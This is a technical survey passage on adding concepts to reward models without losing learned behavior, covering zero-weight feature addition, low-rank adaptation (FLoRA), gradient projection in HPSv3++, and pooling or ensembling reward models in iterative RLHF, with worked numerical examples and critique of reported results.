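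These experiments come close to adding exactly one concept to a reward model, but they don't separately retest the rest of the learned behavior. Bobu and colleagues measured the error of the whole reward, so greater accuracy near the laptop could hide lower accuracy on height.

### What a zero weight preserves

The new feature starts with a weight of zero, so the new cost of any path is $C(\tau) + 0 \cdot \Phi_{\text{new}}(\tau) = C(\tau)$. Every score, margin and best path stays the same, even in positions that nobody has tested, so the arm also still carries coffee over the laptop.

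When the new weight is $w > 0$, the cost difference between two paths shifts by $w$ times the difference in their laptop feature. If two paths are equally close to the laptop, their cost difference stays the same. For other pairs, the ranking can reverse even though every old weight is fixed, as it did in the weighted sum of chatbot rewards.

In an example with invented numbers, the old features are height and closeness to a person, each with a weight of 1. The arm plans to go straight over the laptop, and a person pushes it onto the path around the far side. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the laptop weight rises from 0 to 0.5. If all weights can change, the height weight also falls from 1 to 0.6, because the path around the far side happens to be higher.

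| Path | Height | Near person | Over laptop | Old cost | Cost if only the new weight moves | Cost if all weights move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Around the far side | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Past the person | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Under both rules, the arm now passes close to the person, and freezing the old weights does not prevent this. The arm used to stay away from people because the straight path scored best, and the closeness weight never affected its choice. To keep the arm away now, a designer would have to send it around the far side, which requires raising the old closeness weight above 3 and setting the laptop weight above 0.8.

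If all weights change, a second side effect is that the lower height weight applies on every table, including those without a laptop. The arm will then accept more height on any table if that lets it do better on other features.

Another push, away from the person, would raise the closeness weight, and the method is designed for such repeated corrections. Finding the untested weight first would be safer. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for such weights in people's demonstrations. A feature that people consistently optimize varies little between demonstrations, so wide variation suggests that the demonstrations don't establish how much the feature matters. Their robot names these features in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address them.

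The learned feature can also differ from the concept the person had in mind. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to train on positions and orientations together because the network picked up accidental correlations between them, so they trained on one or the other. A laptop feature that has small positive values far from any laptop changes scores there too.

### When corrections accumulate

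A household robot would receive many corrections, and each could add a feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tests repeated corrections on a simulated arm. A person types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model writes the code for a matching feature, and the robot relearns its weights from demonstrations. The researchers ran sequences of five corrections, changing the objects on the table between them. After each correction, they tested the updated feature set on all five stages, including the earlier ones.

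A baseline that only added features got worse as corrections accumulated. It kept features that turned out to be irrelevant and failed to extend narrow ones, so a rule about a laptop didn't cover a phone. The new method, FLEX, can also broaden a feature (from laptops to electronics) or remove one. It learned the person's preference after one or two corrections and did well on every stage from then on. In a simpler grid world, where 1 is the best possible reward and 0 the worst, FLEX scored 0.99 when a correction required all three operations, while the baseline scored 0.69.

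Keeping every old feature is a poor way to preserve behavior if the robot relearns the weights each time, because when there are few demonstrations, each surplus feature gives the robot another wrong way to explain them. Removing features is also risky, because a mistake immediately deletes an accepted concept. In 105 separate trials of each operation, the language model made the wrong decision 4 times when removing features, 6 when broadening them and 9 when adding them.

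### Starting at zero inside a neural network

Most reward models and policies are neural networks with no list of features to append to, but a zero start works for them too. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, used it on the policy of a simulated humanoid robot 1.91 meters tall. The policy read 253 numbers describing the robot and its surroundings, and Bora wanted to add 21 more that describe a leg movement to follow. Normally a network with a different number of inputs has to start training from scratch. Bora placed the new inputs $x_{\text{new}}$ after the old ones and filled their first-layer weights with zeros:

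$$\begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ x_{\text{new}} \end{bmatrix} = Wx.$$

The widened network reproduced the old policy's actions to within 0.00001. Training can still change the zero weights, because each weight's gradient depends on its input and not on its current value.

This exact match holds only until the next training step, which can change the old weights as well as the new ones. In Bora's training logs, walking performance was similar before and after the widened stage, with velocity-tracking scores of 0.758 and 0.733, but Bora warns against comparing them because the training conditions differed. The training used a curriculum, which makes the task harder as the robot improves, and the saved model did not include the curriculum's current level. At one restart, the top speed in training fell from 1.7 to 1.0 meters per second and stayed there for 2,000 iterations,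 so the robot got no practice at its fastest walking even though the weights had carried over intact. These results come from a single training run in simulation, and they concern a policy, not a reward model.

### Catastrophic reward forgetting

*FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) applies the zero start to a neural network reward model to change how a robot does a task it has already learned. In the main example, a simulated arm knows how to close a drawer, and the user wants it to work from the right side. The original reward model learned from 5,000 preference pairs, and the researchers collected another 200 that favored the new style.

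When Marta and colleagues continued training the reward model on only the 200 pairs, it gave high scores only to a narrow set of movements. A policy trained on these scores learns to avoid the left side, but it may push the table from the right instead of closing the drawer. They call this catastrophic reward forgetting. The new pairs cover a small part of what the arm can do and don't constrain the scores for other movements.

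Their remedy is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that comes from language models. It freezes each original weight matrix $\psi_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that a layer with input $c$ computes

$$h = \psi_0\, c + \psi_B \psi_A\, c.$$

Training changes only $\psi_A$ and $\psi_B$. The hidden layers are 256 units wide and the rank, the inner dimension of the product, is 16, so the two matrices hold 8,192 numbers in total, compared with 65,536 in the full matrix. With fewer numbers to adjust, the model is less likely to overfit 200 pairs.

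$\psi_A$ starts with random values and $\psi_B$ with all zeros, so their product is zero and the adapted model initially gives exactly the old scores. If both matrices started at zero, neither could ever change, because the gradient of each is a product that includes the other.

### The trade-off between task and style

Marta and colleagues compared FLoRA with three other methods on six simulated tasks. In three tasks, an arm closes a drawer or presses a button, and the new style is to stay out of the left side. In the other three, a walking or running robot should hold its body or head higher. The first baseline simply fine-tunes all weights. The second, SURF, adds training pairs by labeling those on which the model is already confident and by cropping movements. The third, co-training, mixes the new pairs with the original data, which a developer may no longer have.

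Each policy was trained from scratch on the adapted reward, so a poor result on the original task can't come from the policy forgetting an earlier skill. This makes the robot experiments a cleaner test of the reward model than either ChatGPT case.

The table shows the average return over five runs, first on the original task and then on the style. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

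| Task and number of new pairs | FLoRA | SURF | Co-training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer, 200 | 3576 / −94 | 3506 / −126 | 2432 / −29 | 2971 / −18 |
| Close drawer, 400 | 4622 / −3.9 | 4203 / −1.0 | 3663 / −3.0 | 3412 / −10.7 |
| Press button, 200 | 1044 / −13 | 738 / −21 | 1035 / −4.9 | 210 / −22 |
| Press button behind wall, 200 | 1134 / −14 | 1258 / −16 | 952 / −6.6 | 393 / −18 |
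| Walker, 50 | 482 / 633 | 577 / 775 | 561 / 826 | 328 / 722 |
| Cheetah, 20 | 429 / −92 | 226 / −49 | 294 / −116 | 210 / −56 |
| Quadruped, 50 | 166 / 861 | 146 / 863 | 123 / 860 | 99 / 806 |

The comparison covers twelve settings, including the larger budgets for the other five tasks. Fine-tuning had the lowest original return in eleven of them, which is good evidence that it damages the old reward. FLoRA had the highest original return in eight settings and tied for the highest in one, but it had the highest style return in only two.

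The drawer task with 200 pairs, which introduces the problem, is among the weaker pieces of evidence. FLoRA leads fine-tuning on the original task by about 600, but both averages carry an uncertainty of roughly 900, and fine-tuning adopted the style far better. The paper's headline figure is a combined return 19% above the baselines in this task. That figure adds the returns for the original task and the style, so it depends almost entirely on the original task, whose returns are in the thousands. The evidence is much stronger with 400 pairs, where FLoRA beats fine-tuning on both the original task and the style. In the button task, forgetting the original behavior can also hurt the new style, because a fine-tuned arm that seldom reaches the button scores poorly on both.

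Surprisingly, co-training had a lower original return than FLoRA in eleven of the twelve settings, even though it had access to all the old data. Marta and colleagues don't explain why. Co-training did better than FLoRA on style in seven settings, so the results may simply reflect a different balance between original return and style. Combining FLoRA with SURF gave a higher original return than either alone in all twelve settings.

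The simulated labeler ranked movements by the sum of the original and style rewards, so the new pairs still contained information about the old task. Labels from real users who care only about style might cause more forgetting. The results table also omits the unadapted reward model, so it shows which method preserves more of the original performance but not how much each method lost.

The two tests on real robots were small. In the first, a four-legged robot had to follow a person while staying on one side. With FLoRA, the robot got within half a meter of its goal in 13 of 20 attempts, compared with 15 for SURF and 2 for fine-tuning. It nearly collided with the person 2 times, compared with 8 for SURF and 4 for fine-tuning. In the second test, a robot arm had to close a drawer slowly. Over six attempts, FLoRA pushed the drawer an average of 2.58 cm, compared with 1.40 cm for SURF and 0.05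 cm for fine-tuning. FLoRA was also the slowest. None of the methods closed the drawer completely, because its spring behaved differently from the simulated one.

### Whether frozen weights prevent forgetting

FLoRA never changes an original weight, but it can still change the original reward. An old input $c$ keeps its old output from a layer only if $\psi_B \psi_A c = 0$, and nothing in the training enforces this. The added matrices respond to 16 directions in the 256-dimensional input, and 16 random directions would capture about a quarter of the length of a typical input.

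Marta and colleagues measured how much each method changed the reward in the drawer task using the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions while ignoring differences that cannot affect the best policy. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. FLoRA ended up 0.216 from the original reward, SURF 0.257, co-training 0.311 and fine-tuning 0.327. The distance is calculated from a correlation, so these figures mean that FLoRA's reward correlates with the original at about 0.91 and the fine-tuned one at about 0.79. The distance includes both changes that the new style requires and unwanted ones, without separating them.

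Because the original model is frozen, a developer can recover it exactly by removing the two added matrices. After fine-tuning, this is impossible unless someone kept a copy. A single scaling factor also controls the strength of the added part. On the cheetah task, increasing it improved the style but lowered the original return, so a developer can adjust this trade-off without collecting new data.

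An even simpler design shows that freezing part of a reward model does not guarantee that its earlier behavior is preserved. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) keeps an existing reward function unchanged and adds a learned correction to its output. In a button-pressing task, fine-tuning an existing reward stalled at 20% success, while adding a correction to the same reward reached 100%. The researchers then reversed the sign of a prior reward, so that it penalized progress toward the button. A policy trained on the reversed reward alone failed, but adding the learned correction again produced 100% success, because the correction had learned to invert the frozen reward. This helps when the old reward is wrong, but a correction could also override a reward that developers had validated.

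Cao and colleagues limit the correction to between −1 and 1 at each step. It can therefore change the difference between two moments' scores by at most 2, so it cannot reverse their ranking if their old scores differ by more than that. The old reward is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so if its scores are roughly normally distributed, only about 16% of random pairs are that far apart. A tighter limit would protect more rankings but reduce how much the new concept could change the reward.

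Evidence from language models also suggests that low-rank adaptation reduces forgetting partly by learning less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on BERT, an early language model, trained on one text task after another. Compared with updating all the weights, low-rank adaptation reduced average forgetting from 19.9% to 0.6%, but it also reduced final average accuracy from 64.5% to 59.5%. Since the model trained with low-rank adaptation forgot less but was still less accurate at the end, it must have learned the tasks less well in the first place.

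In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain low-rank adaptation caused a substantial loss of earlier knowledge. Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for the old material raised accuracy on it from 60.9% to 65.9%, but reduced or slowed new learning. Varying the strength of the penalty produced a full curve of old accuracy against new. The same kind of curve for each of the robot methods would show which one preserves the most of the original task at a given level of style, which single pairs of returns cannot show.

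## An image reward model updated by gradient projection

Gradient projection changes the old weights, whereas low-rank adaptation and learned corrections freeze them and add to them. Before applying each training step, it removes the part that would raise the loss on protected data. *HPSv3++*, a paper from June 2026, uses this method to update HPSv3, a reward model that scores generated images by how well they match the prompt and how good they look. The developers tested on the old benchmark again after the update, but they had also replaced the underlying model, so the results don't isolate the effect of adding one concept.

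### New images and two kinds of label

*HPSv3* (2025) describes the original model. Its developers trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, on about 1.5 million preference pairs. Each pair has two images for the same prompt, and most of the images came from generators that are now outdated.

To cover newer images, HPSv3++ uses about 185,000 prompts, each with six images generated by Qwen-Image, a recent and much stronger generator. Human annotators picked the best and worst of the six for text-following, meaning whether the image shows what the prompt describes. They did the same for aesthetics, which includes realistic anatomy and a lack of visible artifacts. Each best and worst image formed a preference pair.

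After cleaning, about 95,000 text-following pairs and 117,000 aesthetic pairs remained. During cleaning, two automated judges, one of them the original HPSv3, checked every label, and the developers discarded a pair if both judges disagreed with the human. This removed some of the pairs on which people and the old model disagreed, which are the most likely to conflict with the old scores. Preserving old behavior may therefore be harder with unfiltered labels.

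*HPSv3++* uses separate labels for prompt following and visual appeal, but according to its model card, users should take a single number as the reward. If one image follows the prompt better and another looks better, the two kinds of label push the same margin in opposite directions.

### The inner-product test and the projection

Training has two stages, and only the first uses projection. In that stage, the developers updated all the weights during one pass through 191,466 of the new pairs. At each step, they computed the new gradient $g_{\text{new}}$ from a batch of new pairs and the reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ from a batch of reference pairs. The reference pairs came from 285,000 pairs in the training set of HPDv3, the main dataset behind HPSv3. A gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way.

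If the inner product $g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$ is positive, the two gradients are compatible, and the developers apply the new one unchanged. If the inner product is zero or negative, they replace the new gradient with

$$g_{\text{proj}} = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{ref}}.$$

Suppose a model has two weights, with a reference gradient of $(1, 0)$ and a new gradient of $(-1, 2)$. Their inner product is $-1$, so they conflict, and the formula gives $(-1, 2) + (1, 0) = (0, 2)$.

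With a learning rate of 0.1, the original step would move the weights by $(0.1, -0.2)$ and raise the old loss by about 0.1. The projected step moves them by $(0, -0.2)$ and leaves the old loss unchanged. It still lowers the new loss by about 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the original step.

The same holds for any pair of conflicting gradients. For weights $\theta$ and a small learning rate $\eta$, the first-order expansion of the old loss is

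$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{proj}}) \approx L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_{\text{proj}},$$

and the last term vanishes because

$$g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_{\text{proj}} = g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}\, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 = 0.$$

### How a level average can hide a worse case

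The reference gradient is the average of the gradients for the pairs in the batch. Suppose the batch has two pairs, with gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Their average is $(1, 0)$, so the projected step is the same as before. It lowers the loss on the first pair by about 0.2 and raises it on the second by about 0.2.

If the second pair had a margin of 0.1, this rise in loss would mean its margin had fallen to about −0.28, which is a negative flip. If the first pair was already correct, accuracy falls while the average loss stays the same. The projection still helps somewhat, since the original step would have raised the second pair's loss by 0.3.

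The average also gives pairs very unequal weight, because each pair's gradient is scaled by a factor that depends on its margin. This factor is about 0.05 for a margin of 3 and 0.73 for a margin of −1. The reference gradient therefore mostly reflects pairs that the old model got wrong or barely got right. Confident, correct rankings hardly affect it, although developers most want to keep them. Their larger margins do allow more change before the rankings flip.

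### From Orthogonal Gradient Descent to a single reference

The HPSv3++ developers credit their method to Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD), which Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues introduced in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019). Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small image classifier on a series of tasks. In their main experiments, they stored gradients of the model's output for the correct class on 200 examples and made every later step perpendicular to all of them. They used output gradients instead of loss gradients because the loss gradient is close to zero on well-learned examples and so carries little information about what to preserve.

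HPSv3++ uses one averaged gradient of the loss in place of OGD's stored set of gradients. It projects only when a new update conflicts with that gradient, so training can still improve the old loss, whereas OGD tries to keep old outputs unchanged. HPSv3++ also recomputes its reference gradient at every step, which requires access to the old data, while OGD computes its gradients once and relies on them staying roughly accurate. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that OGD resists forgetting in an idealized regime where these gradients do not change during training. Real networks only approximate this regime.

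The HPSv3++ formula matches A-GEM, an older method from *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018). A-GEM is a faster version of GEM, which sets a separate constraint for each earlier task and finds the closest step that satisfies all of them. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that GEM gives the better guarantee against forgetting any single task, while A-GEM's is better on average.

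The table shows the approximate change in loss after one step under each of these rules in the two-weight example, with each old pair treated as a separate task.

| Update rule | New data | First old pair | Second old pair | Old average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | −0.50 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| One averaged reference (A-GEM, HPSv3++) | −0.40 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| One constraint per pair (GEM) | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.05 |
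| Perpendicular to every pair (OGD) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only two weights, protecting both pairs leaves almost no room to learn. A model with billions of weights has far more room, but storing its gradients becomes a problem. The released HPSv3++ weights take 17.6 GB, and a gradient stored at the same precision would be about as large, so 200 gradients would need roughly 3.5 TB.

A single averaged reference can work well. Farajtabar and colleagues trained a classifier on five versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels scrambled differently. After training on the fifth version, accuracy on the first was 60.6% with ordinary training, 79.5% with OGD and 85.5% with A-GEM. Unlike *HPSv3++*, this experiment included a run without any projection.

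### Curvature, small batches and the optimizer

The first-order argument leaves out the curvature of the loss. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) construct a case where the old loss is half the squared distance from the best weights and every step is exactly perpendicular to the gradient of that loss. The weights then spiral outward. If each step is a tenth of the current distance, the loss grows by 1% per step and is 2.7 times as high after 100 steps. With ten times as many steps, each a tenth as long, it grows by only about 10% in total. The HPSv3++ developers used a very small learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which should limit this kind of error.

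Sampling adds another error. The reference batch held only 16 of the 285,000 pairs, two on each of eight processors. Suppose the average gradient over all the reference pairs is $(1, 0)$, but the sampled batch gives $(1, 0.6)$. The inner product of the sampled gradient with the new gradient $(-1, 2)$ is $+0.2$, so the test detects no conflict. The full step goes ahead and raises the average old loss by about 0.1.

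The optimizer can also undo the projection. The developers trained with AdamW, a version of Adam. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. For example, a reference gradient of $(1, 1)$ is perpendicular to a projected gradient of $(2, -2)$. If recent gradients had a typical size of 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, AdamW turns the projected gradient into $(0.5, -2)$, which is no longer perpendicular to the reference gradient. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 then raises the old loss by about 0.15.

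Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, measured a related effect in language models. When they halved the part of the gradient in protected directions, Adam's estimate of the gradient's size shrank too, so the effective learning rate in those directions roughly doubled. On a difficult sequence of eight text domains, projection reduced the forgetting score only from 13.2 to between 12.5 and 12.8. On an easier sequence, the best projection method reduced it from 12.6 to 10.3. Their methods protect a slowly changing set of directions, while the reference gradient in HPSv3++ changes at every step, so the effect in HPSv3++ could be larger or smaller.

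One remedy is to project Adam's output instead of its input. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports that this worked for agents learning a series of games, but Ma and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model, to label sentiment with codes. They retested the model on 23 old questions, then on 120 others with a stricter scoring rule, all of which it had answered correctly before the fine-tuning. The table shows averages over eight runs, in percent.

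| Method | 23 old questions | 120 old questions, strict | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 5.4 | 3.7 | 92.4 |
| One averaged reference, before Adam | 97.8 | 54.6 | 92.0 |
| One averaged reference, after Adam | 7.1 | 3.7 | 93.2 |
| One reference per category, before Adam | 96.7 | 77.4 | 89.0 |
| One reference per category, after Adam | 70.7 | 24.3 | 93.6 |
| Replay of old examples | 97.8 | 74.0 | 93.8 |

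HPSv3++ appears to use the method in the second row, an averaged reference applied before the optimizer. That method looked almost perfect on the small test but lost nearly half the answers on the larger one. Separate references for each category preserved more answers but did somewhat worse on the new task. Replay did about as well on the old questions without doing worse on the new task. Replay would be easy to try in HPSv3++ because the developers already load old pairs and compute gradients on them at every step.

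### What the ablation shows

The main evidence for HPSv3++ is an ablation, which compares versions with and without particular components by the percentage of test pairs each ranks correctly.

| Version | HPDv3 (old benchmark) | Aesthetics | Text-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HPSv3 | 76.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| HPSv3 with the new backbone | 77.6 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| After the projection stage | 76.5 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
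| After the second stage | 86.7 | 79.1 | 88.1 |

The developers replaced the backbone, the underlying vision-language model, with a newer one before the projection stage. From that starting point, projection training lowered the score on the old benchmark by 1.1 percentage points and raised the scores for aesthetics by 7.5 points and text-following by 12.4.

That trade is less good than it looks, because the original HPSv3 already scored 74.5% on aesthetics, and nearly all of the aesthetic gain recovers what the change of backbone had lost. However, the original's scores on the two new tests are probably too high, because it helped filter the data and some of the pairs it got wrong never reached the test sets.

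Changing the backbone raised accuracy on HPDv3, the older benchmark, by 0.7 points but lowered accuracy on the newer images by about 6 to 7 points. Developers who tested only on HPDv3 would have missed the drop.

Neither the ablation nor the appendix includes a version trained on the new pairs without projection, so we can't tell how much forgetting the projection prevented. Ordinary fine-tuning might have lowered the score on the old benchmark by ten points or, especially with a single pass and such a small learning rate, by the same 1.1. The developers also don't report how often the inner-product test found a conflict. The projection stage took about two hours on eight processors, so a run without projection would have needed little compute.

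The published figures are compatible with a negative flip rate anywhere from 1.1% to 23.5%, so the small drop in accuracy does not show that few rankings changed. The rate would be 23.5% if the old version had correctly ranked every pair that the new version gets wrong.

The developers report that, after the projection stage, the standard deviation of scores among images for the same prompt doubled for Qwen-Image, from 2.79 to 5.63. It rose only from 3.53 to 3.65 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator. This suggests that the old scores kept their scale, though the order of the images could still have changed.

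### The second stage

In the second stage, the developers did not use projection. They froze most of the backbone and trained the reward head, a small connecting module, and a new component that estimates a generator's capability from its images. The reward head also receives a number for how far the generator has progressed in its own training. The developers used the aesthetic pairs and about 54,000 groups of unlabeled images. Training on the unlabeled groups ranked images from different generators against each other and pushed scores within each group further apart.

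Accuracy on the old benchmark, HPDv3, rose from 76.5% to 86.7%, so the final model's high score there is weak evidence about the effect of projection. Part of the gain may come from recognizing generators. The HPDv3 test pairs compare images from different sources, and a model that can recognize the better generators can rank many pairs correctly without judging the images closely. Generator recognition cannot explain all of the gain, because accuracy also rose on the aesthetic and text-following tests, where both images come from Qwen-Image. The result also depended heavily on the new component. When the developers trained it beforehand and froze it, accuracy on HPDv3 reached only 77.8%.

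### What the reference pairs left out

The final model was slightly less accurate than HPSv3 on two older benchmarks, falling from 66.8% to 66.0% on ImageReward and from 72.2% to 70.5% on PickScore. The *HPSv3* paper reports 72.8% for HPSv3 on PickScore, which would make that drop a little larger.

HPSv3 had been trained on 120,000 pairs from ImageReward and 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore. The reference pairs came only from HPDv3, so the inner-product test apparently never checked a step against either dataset. This could explain the losses, but the developers report results on these two benchmarks only for the final model, so the new backbone or the second stage could be responsible instead.

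The new reward also had mixed effects on the generators trained with it. Annotators preferred images from a Qwen-Image model trained on HPSv3++ over those from one trained on HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons. But CLIPScore, an automated measure of how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 0.281 to 0.261 over 500 training steps with the new reward, while it ended at 0.276 with the old one. On FLUX.1-dev, another generator, the new reward again led to a lower final CLIPScore but a higher final score on GenEval (0.90 compared with 0.83), which tests whether the right objects appear in the right arrangement.

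Even a reference set that covered all of HPSv3's training data would miss some abilities. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models could tell which of two prompts described an image. HPSv3 averaged 76.5% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they treat as its base model, although HPSv3 was about 10 points better at predicting human preferences on ImageReward. HPSv3's developers name the older Qwen2-VL-7B as the base, so part of the gap in visual understanding may come from the different base model. But Su and colleagues saw a similar loss when they themselves trained a smaller model on preference pairs, and low-rank adaptation barely reduced it.

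Ordinary preference pairs compare two images for one prompt, and a reward model can often pick the preferred image by its appearance without checking what it shows. Gradients from these pairs do little to protect skills such as counting objects or telling left from right. When Su and colleagues added pairs that share an image but have different prompts, the reward model improved at both visual understanding and predicting preferences.

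## Retraining on all past preferences or combining separate reward models

Gradient projection uses old preference pairs only to check each new training step. Developers who still have those pairs can also retrain on them together with the new ones. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes online RLHF as adding new pairs to a dataset each round and training a reward model on all of it. Developers can also keep their old reward models and combine them with the new one. Wolf and colleagues compared both approaches in a small simulation.

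### The loop and its three choices

In each round of their experiment, the current chatbot writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a labeler picks the better one. A new reward model trains on these labels, and the chatbot then trains on the reward model's scores. The labeler compares the updated chatbot's answers in the next round, so the labels reflect the kinds of answers it now gives.

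The reward model starts every round from the same pretrained checkpoint, so anything it keeps from earlier rounds has to come from old data or older reward models. The researchers compared several ways of passing on this information and several starting points for the chatbot.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; all rounds together; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
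| Reward | Latest model; mean score of all models so far; their lowest score; one model with their averaged weights |
| Starting policy | The original chatbot; the latest chatbot; a blend of the two |

The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labeler, and its score, called the gold score, also served as the measure of true quality. The chatbot had 410 million parameters, and the trained reward models had 70 or 160 million. Every configuration ran for four rounds. All used eight random seeds except the baseline with only the latest data, the latest reward model and the original chatbot as the starting point, which used four.

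### How much the old preferences helped

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the chatbot's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance whichever data the reward model had trained on. Pooling all the data gave the highest gold scores, with a consistent lead between 50 and 200 nats. The fixed-size sample came second, slightly ahead of the latest data alone. This order had already appeared in the second round.

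The pooled reward model probably owes much of its lead to having more data. In the fourth round, it was trained on 4,000 pairs and the others on 1,000. The fixed-size sample and the latest-only data contain the same number of pairs, so comparing them shows more directly what older pairs contribute, and there the benefit was small. Wolf and colleagues connect the result to an earlier finding that larger training sets reduce over-optimization. Training a fourth-round reward model on 4,000 fresh pairs would have separated the effect of more data from the effect of including older pairs, but they didn't test this. Their result is a good reason to keep valid labels, but weaker evidence that old pairs protect old behavior.

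Gains shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth under every choice. More rounds may not remove it, because the chatbot influences the data that its next reward model learns from. *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that the standard loop ignores this influence when training the chatbot, which leads to a failure the paper calls alignment collapse.

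### Combining reward models and restarting the policy

With the smaller reward models, neither the mean score nor averaged weights clearly improved on the latest reward model alone. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) got a stronger result in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, finding that cautious use of several reward models effectively counters over-optimization. They studied a single round, whereas the reward models in the loop had learned from the answers of different chatbots. With 160-million-parameter reward models, using the mean or the lowest score improved results the most and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Both methods require running every past reward model on every answer, while averaging the weights requires running only one model.

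The results also depended heavily on which version of the chatbot each round of training started from. Restarting from the original chatbot was most reliable. When training continued from the latest chatbot instead, the average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better reward model could not undo what the chatbot had learned from a worse one. Similarly, ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins after the reward that had encouraged it to do so was gone.

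The blend moves the previous starting weights part of the way toward the trained ones:

$$\pi_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}.$$

The starting point is the latest chatbot when $\eta = 1$ and never changes when $\eta = 0$. The blend improved steadily on average, but runs that had over-optimized badly did not recover.

### When old and new labels disagree

The simulated labeler is the same model in every round, so its preferences never change and every old label remains correct. The study therefore tests whether fresh data improves a reward model's estimate of fixed preferences, without adding a new concept. The researchers also measured how well the trained chatbots scored, rather than how each new reward model ranked the pairs from earlier rounds.

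A new concept can make old labels wrong. In the home-repair example, old pairs prefer the brisk light-switch answer and new pairs prefer the careful one that starts by switching off the power. If a developer pools $n_{\text{old}}$ pairs of the first kind with $n_{\text{new}}$ of the second, the training loss is lowest when

$$r(\text{careful}) - r(\text{brisk}) = \ln\frac{n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{old}}}.$$

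With 300 old pairs and 100 new ones, the careful answer still scores about 1.1 lower than the brisk one. The developer needs more than 300 new pairs to reverse the ranking, and 2,700 for the model to give the careful answer a 90% chance of being preferred. If every round adds the same number of such pairs and the new rule arrives after three rounds, the two answers don't tie until three rounds later. This delay occurs because pooling gives pairs labeled under the old guideline the same weight as pairs labeled under the new one, although only the new guideline is now in force.

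Training on the latest data alone would reverse the ranking at once, but could also discard the pairs about hanging pictures. To keep those pairs, the developer has to find the old labels that the new rule contradicts and correct or remove them.

Combining reward models doesn't resolve the conflict either. Suppose four models score answers on a comparable scale. Three old models each score the two answers 1.8 and 0.8, as before, while a new one scores them 0.3 and 2.0.

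| Reward | Brisk answer | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three old models | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| New model | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Mean of all four | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| Lowest of the four | 0.3 | 0.8 |

When the reward models' scores are averaged, the old models outweigh the new model, so the new rule isn't enforced. Using the lowest score enforces it in this case, because one model's low score is enough to lower the combined score. But this also makes it hard to relax an old rule. If the old models penalize an answer that the new guidelines allow, the combined score stays low however highly the new model rates it.

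### Pooling in a production chatbot

Meta's developers pooled human labels to train reward models for the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* reports how accurately four successive models, each trained on all the data available at the time, ranked pairs from four batches. The table shows accuracy in percent for conversations that annotators read and judged afterwards.

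| Data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

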